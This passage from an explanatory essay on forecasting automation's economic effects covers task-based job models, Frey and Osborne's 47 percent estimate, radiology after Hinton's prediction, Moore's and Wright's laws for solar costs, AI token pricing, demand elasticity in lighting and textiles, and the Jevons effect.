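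The assumption about engineering cost has probably aged worst. It supposes that a company must adapt a model to each task, but general-purpose models can now interpret many kinds of images without special training. Svanberg and colleagues foresaw this but doubted that such models would replace specialised ones, because companies keep much of the relevant data private. Their cost estimates are also uncertain for the roughly 40 percent of tasks that need more than 95 percent accuracy, because the researchers had no data on systems that accurate.

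The first version of the model allowed only two choices, a worker or a machine. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same team, also lets companies buy a less accurate system and keep people for the work it can't handle. This is often the cheapest option, because going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost far more than reaching good accuracy. The paper found that about 11 percent of pay for vision tasks was worth automating when each company built its own system, mostly through partial automation. As in the first version, the percentage rose sharply when companies could share a system. The 11 percent figure is lower than the earlier one, but the two come from different models, so the difference doesn't show that automation became less attractive after 2024.

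### The 47 percent figure

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that about 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of being automated. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then used a statistical model to extend these labels to 702 occupations, based on O\*NET's ratings of how much each one needs abilities such as dexterity, originality and persuasion. They counted an occupation as high-risk if the model put its probability of automation above 70 percent.

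Frey and Osborne claimed only that computers could do almost half of all jobs after an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". They said they were not estimating how many jobs companies would actually automate, and they made no break-even calculation. Many people still took the number as a forecast that those jobs would disappear. Checking whether employment fell is a fair test of that forecast, but too strict a test of what Frey and Osborne wrote.

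The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, came closest to running that test. Its own estimate of the share of jobs at high risk was much lower, averaging 14 percent across countries, with 10 percent in the US. Georgieff and Milanez's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* (OECD, 2021) examines employment in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. Employment grew in every country, and no more slowly in those at higher risk. Within countries, however, it grew by only 6 percent in high-risk occupations, compared with 18 percent in low-risk ones.

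The risk scores therefore gave some indication of which occupations would grow slowly, but were poor at predicting whether jobs would disappear. The comparison doesn't establish that automation caused the slower growth. It is also only indirect evidence about the 47 percent estimate, because it used the OECD's measure and ended six years after Frey and Osborne published, before a full decade had passed.

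Frey and Osborne's scores did worse in a different comparison. Svanberg and colleagues tested how well several measures explained unemployment risk across broad groups of US occupations from 2010 to 2020. Frey and Osborne's scores explained 0.1 percent of the variation. A measure by Arntz and colleagues, who scored the tasks within jobs instead of whole occupations, explained 10.7 percent, and Svanberg and colleagues' own vision measures explained 10.9 percent. Scoring tasks seems to help, but the vision measures were created after the period they explain, so their result wasn't a forecast, and they still left most of the variation unexplained.

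Scores designed specifically for AI did not predict job losses in those years either. Across 23 countries, the OECD found no clear relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and its employment growth from 2012 to 2019. Among occupations with heavy computer use, those more exposed to AI grew faster.

### Radiology

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most.

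Demand for radiologists went up instead. The number practising in the United States grew by about 10 percent over the next ten years, according to an economist interviewed in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa) reports that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year. The radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic, a leading hospital group that uses more than 250 AI models across its departments, grew by 55 percent after Hinton's forecast. Hinton said in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

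He has a reasonable case on image analysis. By 2017 a model called CheXNet could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) reports that AI cut human reading by 44 and 46 percent in two large trials of breast screening, with no loss of accuracy. A radiologist remained responsible for the result in both trials. Both also compared AI with a system in which two people read every scan, so hospitals where one person reads each scan have less reading to cut.

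Better image analysis did not replace radiologists, partly because they also plan examinations, advise other doctors and perform procedures. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images, though some who work remotely do little else.

Rules on payment and liability also protect the radiologist's role. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that software makes alone. Some hospital managers think these rules are now the main obstacle to replacing radiologists with AI. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, which disagrees with them, quotes the head of New York City's public hospitals as saying that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists".

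Cheaper and faster reading may also lead doctors to order more scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, Vancouver General Hospital's radiologists became 27 percent more productive at X-rays and 98 percent more productive at CT scans within a year. The number of scans per insured American rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, and Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. Scanners also improved in those years, so the switch to digital images doesn't account for the whole rise in scans. More recently, an ageing population and wider health insurance have increased demand for scans, so the growth in radiologists' numbers doesn't show that AI created work for them.

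Langlotz (2025), a radiologist at Stanford, made a task-level forecast for the same occupation in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*. He divided radiologists' time into tasks and estimated how 15 kinds of AI would change each one. AI that drafts reports, for instance, would save 20 percent of reading time, and AI would clear half of all mammograms without a person looking at them. He predicted that radiologists would need 33 percent fewer hours for the same scans within five years, with a range of 14 to 49 percent. He used his own judgement for many of the inputs because nobody has measured them.

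Langlotz expects growth in scanning to more than offset the reduction in radiologists' hours. On his central estimate, scans would have to increase by about 8 percent a year to keep total hours constant. CT, MRI and similar scans grew by about 7 percent a year over the past decade, nearly doubling, and at that rate the two effects would roughly cancel out. He also thinks his estimates of the hours saved are high, since few hospitals will adopt every tool. His conclusion that radiologists will keep their jobs is therefore plausible, but it depends on a growth rate for scans that his model doesn't forecast.

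### What task forecasts leave out

Hinton's advice and the popular reading of the 47 percent both assumed that AI would be adopted wherever it was feasible. *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (Lee, 2026) lists factors that affect adoption but aren't included in scores of what AI can do, such as the cost of complementary investments, the availability of data, and whether managers and workers accept the system.

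Even forecasters who compare costs can miss the cost of integration. The accuracy of a radiology model can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on images from a different hospital, so each hospital has to test or retrain the model. A forecaster who counted only running costs would have wrongly predicted that hospitals would adopt CheXNet at once, because it is free and can classify an X-ray in under a second on an ordinary graphics card.

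Adopting a technology sometimes saves nothing. By 2010, radiologists used an earlier kind of detection software on about 74 percent of American mammograms, encouraged by an extra payment that Medicare offered until 2018. In a study of 43 clinics, those that adopted the software carried out 20 percent more biopsies without finding more cancer.

Using a fixed list of tasks can make a forecast of savings too high or too low. AI can add work, as when software flags findings that a radiologist then has to check, or when a hospital needs people to build and monitor its models. The Mayo Clinic's radiology department has an AI team of 40. But a company that redesigns its whole operation around a technology may save far more than the combined savings on separate tasks. Svanberg and colleagues left such redesign out of their model, although they noted that it had mattered greatly with electricity.

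Task models leave out new products. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic are testing an algorithm that looks for signs of pancreatic cancer up to two years before doctors would normally find it. No one does this work today, so there is no wage to compare with the machine's cost, and a task model values it at zero. Research on jobs has the same gap. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *AI and jobs* and knew of no academic work that systematically tries to predict new occupations.

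Ignoring adoption and integration makes a forecast too high or too early, while ignoring new products makes it too low. So when a forecast total turns out about right, it may be partly because these errors cancelled out.

Researchers who construct exposure scores often reply that they did not mean to forecast employment. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) calculates scores for 141 countries and describes the result as "not a forecast of adoption, wages, or net employment losses". A high score means that AI could save time on much of a country's work, and employers might respond by hiring fewer people or by producing more.

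This is a fair defence of Frey and Osborne too. The scores do contain information, since Murugan and colleagues found that people in more exposed countries use AI more. A difference of 0.10 in the score, less than half the gap between the highest and lowest countries, was associated with twelve times as much use of the chatbot Claude per working-age person. But richer countries also have higher scores, and their people can more easily afford AI, so exposure may not fully explain the difference in use.

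An exposure score that doesn't forecast employment can't support a claim that a given share of jobs will disappear. Some newer measures include part of what a forecast needs. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) counts a task as exposed only if existing technology can do a significant part of it with sufficient quality and reliability and at a workable cost. It then assesses separately whether the technology would replace labour on that task. Turning such a score into a forecast still requires estimates of how fast costs will fall and how soon companies will switch to the technology.

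## Forecasting how far the price will fall

A market-size extrapolation doesn't need a price. Revenue can grow by 20 percent a year because the price stays the same and the quantity sold grows by 20 percent, or because the price falls by 40 percent and the quantity sold doubles. For example, Damodaran valued Uber in 2014 without assuming a fare per ride.

A task model has to include a price, because the machine's cost determines which tasks are worth automating. Forecasters often default to today's cost for every future year. A task model of the town built when machine translation cost $9 a page would have given a saving of $1 a page and missed most of what happened once the price reached $1. Svanberg and colleagues avoided this by letting costs fall by 10, 20 or 50 percent a year, but those rates were scenarios rather than forecasts. Researchers who study energy costs have tested rules for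 predicting how fast costs fall.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former head of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more generally, for any cost that falls by a fixed percentage a year:

cost after t years = C₀ × (1 − d)^t

C₀ is the cost today and d is the yearly fall. Wright's law, which goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft production, links cost to cumulative production, the total number of units ever made:

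cost = C₀ × (X / X₀)^(−w)

X₀ is cumulative production today, X is cumulative production at the later date, and w determines how steeply the cost falls. Every doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). The graph of this relationship is the experience curve.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated both rules for solar modules, the panels that turn sunlight into electricity. Over about 40 years, the price fell by an average of 11.4 percent a year, while cumulative production grew by about 37 percent a year. The estimate of w was 0.38, which means each doubling of cumulative production cut the price by 23 percent.

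Under Moore's law, a module that costs $1 per watt today will cost 0.886^10 dollars in ten years, or 30 cents. Wright's law also requires a forecast of production. Ten more years of 37 percent annual growth would multiply cumulative production by 24, which is 4.6 doublings. Reducing the price by 23 percent per doubling also gives 30 cents.

The economist Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why the answers agree. Suppose cumulative production grows from X₀ to X at a constant rate r while cost falls at a constant rate m, both continuously compounded. The elapsed time is then ln(X/X₀)/r, and substituting this into Moore's law gives Wright's law with w = m/r. For solar modules, w = 0.121/0.318 = 0.38. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues found that this relationship held closely across 62 technologies. They also compared forecasts from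 several rules and found that Wright's law was the most accurate, with Moore's law nearly as accurate.

Large swings in yearly production would make the two rules easier to tell apart, since under Wright's law the cost should fall faster in years when factories make more. But cumulative production smooths out these swings, and in most of the data it looks like a steady exponential trend.

The rules give different forecasts once production growth slows. If factories kept making solar modules at today's yearly rate for ten years, cumulative production would rise only 3.7-fold. The module would then cost 61 cents under Wright's law and still 30 cents under Moore's. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) say that growth in solar and wind power will have to slow at some point, because at present rates the two would supply all the world's useful energy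 by about 2036. They forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with slower growth. They consider it an open question which rule is better.

The choice matters more to a government than to a forecaster, because if making more units causes the cost to fall, subsidies can make it fall faster. Lafond and colleagues warn that the data show only a correlation, and that falling costs can also increase production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

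### The solar projections for 2010 to 2020

Solar power is a well-documented test of these rules against more elaborate models. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installing a solar power system would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams had produced them with integrated assessment models, which simulate energy and the economy together to find how the world could meet a climate target. The projected falls averaged 2.6 percent a year and were all below 6 percent, but the cost actually fell by 15 percent a year.

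A system that cost $100 in 2010 cost about $20 in 2020. The average projected rate would have put the 2020 cost at $77, and none of the projected rates would have put it below $54.

Such models commonly include learning through Wright's law, but the modellers had also added limits. Some set a floor below which the cost of solar power could never fall, and some capped how fast the world could install it. In these models, cheaper solar power leads to more installation, which makes solar power cheaper still. Many of the models also assume that people foresee future costs perfectly. Without limits, a model can end up replacing the energy system faster than anyone could build the panels.

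But nobody knew where to set the limits, and each one raised the projected cost, because a cap on installation reduces the number of doublings and a cost floor stops the fall once the cost reaches it. Actual solar costs have repeatedly dropped below the floors. Way and colleagues conclude that the limits were probably an important cause of the error, though they did not rerun the models without them.

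Modellers call their results projections rather than forecasts because each one depends on a scenario, such as a particular climate policy. A projection that assumes no climate policy isn't wrong just because governments subsidised solar power. This excuses some of the 2,905 projections, but even those that assumed very ambitious policies had costs falling by less than 6 percent a year.

Way and colleagues also applied Wright's law to past solar data and found that most later costs fell within its 95 percent ranges. This was easier than the modellers' task, because the calculation used the actual growth in installation, which nobody knew in advance. A forecast published in 2010 is better evidence. It used Wright's law to predict the cost of solar power in 2020, and it was far more accurate than any projection from the integrated assessment models or the International Energy Agency.

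Projections have improved since then but may still be too high. *The future arrived early*, a pv magazine article on a review of 40 studies, reports that most of them put the cost of a large solar plant in 2050 at $160 to $630 per kilowatt. The global average is already about $500, which discredits only the upper end of that range. The article attributes the high projections to outdated assumptions, including too few doublings of cumulative production.

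### Tests on many technologies

One successful forecast for solar power could be luck, or the example could have been chosen with hindsight. Backtesting forecasts for many technologies reduces this problem. The researcher picks a past year, makes a forecast using only the data up to that year, and compares the forecast with what happened.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this with Moore's law for 53 technologies, including transistors, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. They based each forecast on only six years of data and looked up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. They wanted to know whether the errors were as large as theory predicts. In its simplest form, their formula for the expected squared error, measured on the logarithm of cost, is

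K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is how much the cost varies around its trend from year to year, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term covers future shocks, and the second covers error in the estimated trend. With an adjustment for shocks that persist from one year to the next, the formula matched the actual errors well.

Because these errors are large, the method can predict with some confidence that a price will fall, but only roughly how far. Solar modules cost 82 cents per watt in 2013. The full formula gives a central forecast of about 15 cents in 2030, with a 95 percent range from about 2 cents to more than $1. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5 percent.

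Lafond and colleagues repeated the exercise with Wright's law on 51 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law, even though they gave it actual later production figures. Way and colleagues report that this line of testing covers roughly 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, and that the errors were close to the predicted size up to 20 years ahead.

The selection of technologies makes these results look better than they should. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that had not clearly become cheaper, including nuclear power and crude oil. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which to drop. The data also came largely from published studies of experience curves, which tend to cover technologies that improve.

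Experts have forecast less accurately than Moore's and Wright's laws, at least on energy. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checks older forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from surveys of experts, and the others applied one of the two laws to the data available at the time. The laws' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. According to CMCC's account of the research, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the laws' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies.

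Both kinds of forecast were usually too high. The sample is small, covering six related technologies over at most ten years, and the researchers warn against applying the result to every technology. But wind power follows the same pattern. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that costs fell far more in five years than experts had predicted in 2015. Experts surveyed in 2020 gave cost forecasts for 2050 that were 50 percent lower than the 2015 forecasts.

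For solar power, extending the trend in unit cost worked better than modelling the whole energy system. This doesn't support extending a trend in revenue, which combines trends in production and price that can end at different times. Solar module production grew by about 37 percent a year while the price fell by 11.4 percent, so sales revenue grew by about 21 percent a year. Way and colleagues forecast only the cost, not how much solar power people would install. Their method supplies an input for a task model, which still needs a separate estimate of demand.

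### Costs that did not fall

Way and colleagues write that, unlike solar power, the vast majority of technologies have kept roughly the same cost over time, after inflation. Coal costs about what it did in the nineteenth century, because better mining methods have only made up for the loss of the easiest deposits. Equipment for capturing carbon dioxide has been in commercial use for 50 years without getting cheaper.

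Farmer and Lafond show that the cost of electricity from new US nuclear plants rose by a factor of two or three over several decades, while experts kept forecasting costs about three times too low. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) calls this kind of cost increase "negative learning". Extending the upward trend might have produced better forecasts than the experts made, but the backtests left out nuclear power, so they don't show whether it would have. The backtests also don't justify assuming that a technology will get cheaper just because people are building more of it.

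It is hard to tell in advance which technologies will improve. Small, standardised products seem to get cheaper faster than large custom-built ones, but Way and colleagues note that this explains only a small part of the differences in how fast technologies get cheaper. For technologies too new to have a cost history, *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* recommends asking experts how complex and customised the design is and estimating a rate of learning from their answers, because experts judge these features well.

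A single product can also combine parts that get cheaper with parts that don't. Baumgärtner and Farmer separated the cost of wind and solar power into components. For solar power, both the modules and everything else, such as wiring, installation and permits, became about 12 percent cheaper each year. Wind turbines became 4 percent cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm did not fall in almost three decades. If that continues, wind power will never cost less than about $35 per megawatt-hour, however cheap the turbines become.

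Way and colleagues criticised floors of this kind, and Farmer worked on both papers. But this floor is based on data about a component that has stayed expensive, whereas the modellers they criticised had assumed theirs. Its prediction can also be tested against later data.

### AI prices

AI companies usually charge by the token, a short chunk of text that a model reads or writes. The price of a token, the price of a given level of ability and the cost of a finished piece of work have moved very differently.

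The price of a given level of ability has fallen fastest. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) collected prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. They sorted the models by score on an index of eight benchmarks and tracked the lowest price at each score level. The lowest price for a model that matched GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years, or 97 percent a year.

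Epoch AI made a similar calculation for six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. Across all the benchmarks and levels of performance, the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate, a factor of 16, is towards the low end. Epoch AI's data cover April 2023 to March 2025, according to its *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. The fastest falls came in the last year of that period, so they may not have continued.

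Tracking the price of the cheapest model probably overstates how much buyers gained. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90 percent less than closed models with the same score. Yet closed models still accounted for most usage in 2025. The open-source share rose from about 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August, then fell to 25 percent by December. Either many buyers could save money by switching, or the tests don't measure some qualities they care about.

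Part of the fall may come from competition rather than better technology. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* found that prices fell more slowly, and at more similar rates, among openly licensed models alone. Several companies can sell the same open model, so its price should stay closer to the cost of running it.

Meanwhile, the average price buyers paid per token hardly changed. During 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. Companies tend to keep a closed model's launch price for as long as they sell it, and often charge the same for its successor. Customers could have paid much less for a model as capable as the previous year's, but many chose a better model at the old price. The median score of the models they used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 within the year.

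A task model needs a third figure, the cost of a finished job. If someone has to check every attempt, and failed attempts have to be repeated, this is

cost per finished job = (model cost + checking cost) / share of attempts that succeed

The table gives a hypothetical example in which a person spends $4 of working time checking each attempt.

| | Old model | New cheap model with the same ability | New leading model |
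|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $0.10 | $10 |
| Tokens per attempt | 2,000 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Model cost per attempt | $0.02 | $0.0002 | $0.50 |
| Attempts that succeed | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Cost per finished job | $8.04 | $8.00 | $5.00 |

The price of the old model's level of ability falls by 99 percent, which saves the employer 4 cents a job. The leading model costs 25 times as much to run as the old one but saves $3.04 a job, because fewer attempts fail. The employer pays the same price per token for it as before. A forecaster who entered 99 percent in a task model as the fall in total cost would greatly overestimate the saving, and one who used the price per token would find no saving.

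The 50,000 tokens reflect how many newer models work. They write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the buyer pays for those tokens too. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the recent progress on benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models. Running the best model through a single benchmark can cost thousands of dollars.

That high cost may not last long for any particular task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that a new ability is expensive at first but quickly gets cheaper. Longer answers don't seem to cancel out the fall in token prices. According to Epoch AI figures quoted on the blog Simian Words, the cost of running a whole test at a fixed level of performance fell about as fast as the price per token. In the case with the largest gap, the factors were 200 and 400 a year. So a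 task model should include both the date when AI can first do a task and the fall in cost after that date.

Extending the AI price series over a decade would be reckless. If the price kept falling a thousandfold every two years, it would fall by a factor of 10^15 in another ten years. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, a ten-year forecast based on two yearly changes has an expected squared error more than four times as large as one based on the 33 changes they had for solar modules, even if AI and solar prices are equally erratic. AI prices are probably more erratic, since Farmer and Lafond found that the fastest-improving technologies are also the least predictable.

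Wright's law doesn't solve this, because it is unclear what to count as production. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, according to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If cumulative computing power grew at that rate while the price of a fixed ability fell by a factor of 40 a year, each doubling would have cut the price by about 94 percent, compared with 23 percent for solar modules. Experience in making chips can hardly explain such a steep fall, so better algorithms and smaller models must account for much of it. No one knows whether they will keep improving as chip sales grow.

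## How demand responds when the price falls

A price forecast gives the cost of using a machine in some future year. To estimate revenue or the benefit to buyers, a forecaster also needs to know how much more people will buy.

### The rule for a constant elasticity

The simplest assumption is that the price elasticity of demand, ε, is the same at every price. The quantity people buy at price p is then

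Q = A × p^(−ε)

where A sets the size of the market. Dividing the quantity after a price change by the quantity before it removes A:

Q₁ / Q₀ = (p₁ / p₀)^(−ε)

Spending (S) is price times quantity, so multiplying both sides by p₁ / p₀ gives

S₁ / S₀ = (p₁ / p₀)^(1−ε)

When the price falls, spending falls if ε is below one, stays the same if ε is one, and rises if ε is above one.

The percentage definition of elasticity works only for small changes. If elasticity is constant at 0.5, a 90 percent price fall raises the quantity sold by 216 percent. Multiplying 90 percent by 0.5 would give only 45 percent.

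Adding up what buyers gain on the old units and the extra ones (the area under the demand curve between the two prices) gives the increase in consumer surplus:

gain = S₀ × (1 − (p₁ / p₀)^(1−ε)) / (1 − ε)

If ε is one, the gain is S₀ × ln(p₀ / p₁). The table shows what happens when the price falls from 1 to 0.1 in a market where people start by buying one unit.

| | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
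| Quantity after the price fall | 3.16 | 10 | 31.6 |
| Spending after the price fall | 0.32 | 1 | 3.16 |
| Gain in consumer surplus | 1.37 | 2.30 | 4.32 |
| Saving computed on the old quantity | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Saving computed on the new quantity | 2.85 | 9 | 28.5 |

The saving on the old quantity is 0.9 in every column because it leaves out the extra units. The saving on the new quantity, which is how Fogel calculated his upper bound for the railroads, values every extra unit at the old price. With an elasticity of 1.5, the first calculation gives about a fifth of the true gain and the second more than six times the true gain.

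The gain also depends on the shape of the demand curve between the two prices. The earlier figure of $22,500 for the town with the translation machine was based on an average value of $5.50 for each extra page. With a constant elasticity of 0.6, more of those pages would be worth just over $1, and the gain would be about $15,100, even though sales and prices would be the same.

### How the two methods go wrong

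A market-size extrapolation forecasts spending, so it can make a large benefit look small. In the first column of the table, sellers lose 68 percent of their revenue, while buyers gain more than the market's total revenue before the price fell. In the middle column, a forecast of constant revenue would be correct but would not show that use had grown tenfold.

A task model that uses today's quantities also leaves out the extra use that a lower price brings. This omission is small when the price falls by 10 percent. With a demand elasticity of one, the saving on the old quantity is then 0.1 of the original spending, and the true gain is about 0.105. When the price falls tenfold, the same model leaves out more than half of the gain.

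*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper on using AI to check and evaluate work, gives an example of such new use. A company that checked a 10 percent sample of its transactions could check all of them once checking is cheap enough. A fixed-quantity model would count only the saving on the original 10 percent. Demand could be elastic until the company checks every transaction and then stop responding to further price cuts, unless the company also decides to check each transaction more thoroughly.

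The paper also lists reasons why use might not grow at all. The extra checks may be worth little, the law may require a person to do them, or integration and human review may cost much more than the AI. In the last case, the total price to the buyer barely changes. In the earlier example, cheaper tokens saved only 4 cents on a job that cost about $8, so even with an elasticity of 2 the employer would order only about 1 percent more jobs.

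### Lighting

Lighting has one of the longest records of falling prices, and it is unusually easy to measure because people have always wanted the same thing, light, from candles, gas lamps and light bulbs. Nordhaus (1996) tested official statistics in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* by building a price index for light itself. He found that conventional measures had understated the growth of lighting output by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the early nineteenth century. Conventional indices left out most of the gain in light that each new kind of lamp produced from the same energy.

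Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, estimated the price and consumption of lighting in Britain over three centuries by combining records of fuel prices and fuel use with the efficiency of each period's lamps. The table uses their figures, in year-2000 pounds, with spending calculated as price times quantity. A lumen-hour is a unit of light, and a wax candle gives off about 13 of them in an hour.

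| | 1800 | 1900 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a million lumen-hours | £8,000 | £250 | £2.50 |
| Lumen-hours used per person in a year | 1,100 | 255,000 | 13 million |
| Spending on light per person | £9 | £64 | £33 |
| Income per person | £1,750 | £3,200 | £17,000 |

The price fell 32-fold during the nineteenth century, and spending per person rose sevenfold. In the twentieth century the price fell a hundredfold, but spending halved even though people had become five times richer.

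Rising incomes also increased the demand for light, so these figures alone don't give the price elasticity. Fouquet and Pearson separated the two effects statistically, using overlapping 50-year periods. They estimated a price elasticity of about 1.2 in the early nineteenth century, rising to 1.7 in the 1860s. It fell below one around 1900 and has since been between 0.4 and 0.8.

Their explanation is that gas, and later kerosene, gave many households their first access to good light. Once people had enough light to work, study and meet friends after dark, they wanted much more of it. By the middle of the twentieth century these activities were ordinary, and cheaper light led to fewer new ones.

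A forecaster in 1900 who knew exactly how far the price would fall could still have badly misjudged spending. With the elasticity of the 1860s, a hundredfold price fall implies a 25-fold rise in spending, before allowing for higher incomes.

A constant elasticity can also seem accurate over a long period because its errors in shorter periods partly cancel. Other researchers had proposed that the price and income elasticities of light are both about one. Fouquet and Pearson point out that, with these elasticities, consumption per person would have risen less than 60-fold in the nineteenth century, when it rose more than 200-fold. In the twentieth century, it would have risen 500-fold, compared with an actual rise of 50-fold. Over the two centuries together, the prediction is too high by a factor of less than three.

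The decade-by-decade estimates are uncertain. For periods around 1850 to 1870, the method gave large negative income elasticities, which Fouquet and Pearson couldn't explain and left out. They accept that some of the pattern may come from their statistical method. The change from elastic to inelastic demand is better supported, because it is visible in the raw spending figures.

### Computers and bandwidth

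Demand for computing went through a long elastic phase. From the 1950s to the 1990s, American companies spent more and more on computers while the price of computing power fell steeply. Part of the increase came from better software and a growing economy, so the rise in spending overstates the response to price.

Spending on computers also understated their benefit. In *The Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare* (1996), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated the area under the demand curve for computing equipment. He found that the equipment produced $50 billion to $70 billion of value beyond its cost in the United States in 1987, which made its total value about three times its cost.

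Telecom companies learned around 2000 that growth in use doesn't guarantee revenue. US internet traffic was roughly doubling each year in the late 1990s, according to the mathematicians Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko. Many people in the industry believed it was doubling every hundred days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, and new equipment greatly increased the data each fibre could carry.

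Traffic kept growing, but the price of long-distance capacity collapsed. If traffic doubles in a year while the price falls by 60 percent, revenue drops by 20 percent. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest network owners, went bankrupt in 2002, though WorldCom had also committed a huge accounting fraud.

The crash shows that the companies were too optimistic about both traffic and price. We can't infer the elasticity of demand for bandwidth from it, because much of the growth in traffic came from people going online for the first time.

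### Jobs in textiles and steel

The same elasticity helps determine whether automation creates or destroys jobs in an industry. Employment is output divided by output per worker. Suppose output per worker rises tenfold and competition cuts the price to a tenth. Output then grows by a factor of 10^ε, and employment changes by a factor of 10^(ε−1). Spending changes by the same factor as employment, so the spending row of the first table also applies to jobs. Employment falls to 32 percent of its old level with an elasticity of 0.5 and more than triples with an elasticity of 1.5.

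The economist James Bessen used this reasoning in *Automation and Jobs* (2019) to explain employment in the American cotton textile and steel industries. During the nineteenth century, machines took over about 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers grew. In both industries, employment rose along with productivity for decades, then fell while productivity kept rising.

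Bessen's explanation is that people value different uses of a product differently. When cloth was expensive, most people owned very few clothes, and even a slightly lower price would make many more uses worthwhile, so each price cut added a lot of demand. Once people had full wardrobes and cloth for curtains and furniture, further price cuts made few new uses worthwhile. The elasticity of demand fell from above one to well below it, so the same kind of technical progress that had created jobs began to eliminate them.

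This account fits the lighting data, which show a similar change in demand. It doesn't explain all the job losses, since imports also took business from American mills and steelworks. It also assumes that companies pass lower costs on to buyers. If they keep the price high, lower costs don't increase demand, and automation reduces employment straight away.

The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. It argues that the effect on workers depends on how productive AI is and on how elastic demand is for the services it makes cheaper.

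### The Jevons effect

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that each improvement to the steam engine "will only accelerate anew the consumption of coal". The Jevons effect is an increase in the total use of a resource because people have learned to use it more efficiently.

An engine that is twice as efficient needs half as much coal for the same work. If the price of coal stays the same and fuel is the only cost, the price of the work halves. Total coal use is then multiplied by 0.5^(1−ε), so it increases only if the elasticity ε is above one. With an elasticity of 0.5, coal use falls by 29 percent rather than 50 percent, because people use more engine power when its price falls. Energy economists call this partial loss of the saving a rebound.

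The size of the rebound depends on how much unmet demand there is. For household lighting, Fouquet and Pearson cite estimates of 5 to 20 percent from a general review of the research, and 50 to 200 percent for poor households in rural India. A rebound above 100 percent is a Jevons effect.

For AI, the resource in a Jevons effect is usually computing power or electricity. The effect requires AI use to grow by more than efficiency does, which under competition is the same condition as a rise in total spending. People sometimes apply the term to any growth in AI use, but use normally grows when a price falls.

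### Short-run estimates for AI

Demirer and colleagues made one of the first estimates of the price elasticity of demand for AI, using their data from the marketplace OpenRouter. They looked at open-source models that several companies host at different prices. Because each company runs the same underlying model, differences in price are less likely to reflect differences in quality. Comparing different models would be misleading, because better models usually cost more and also attract more customers.

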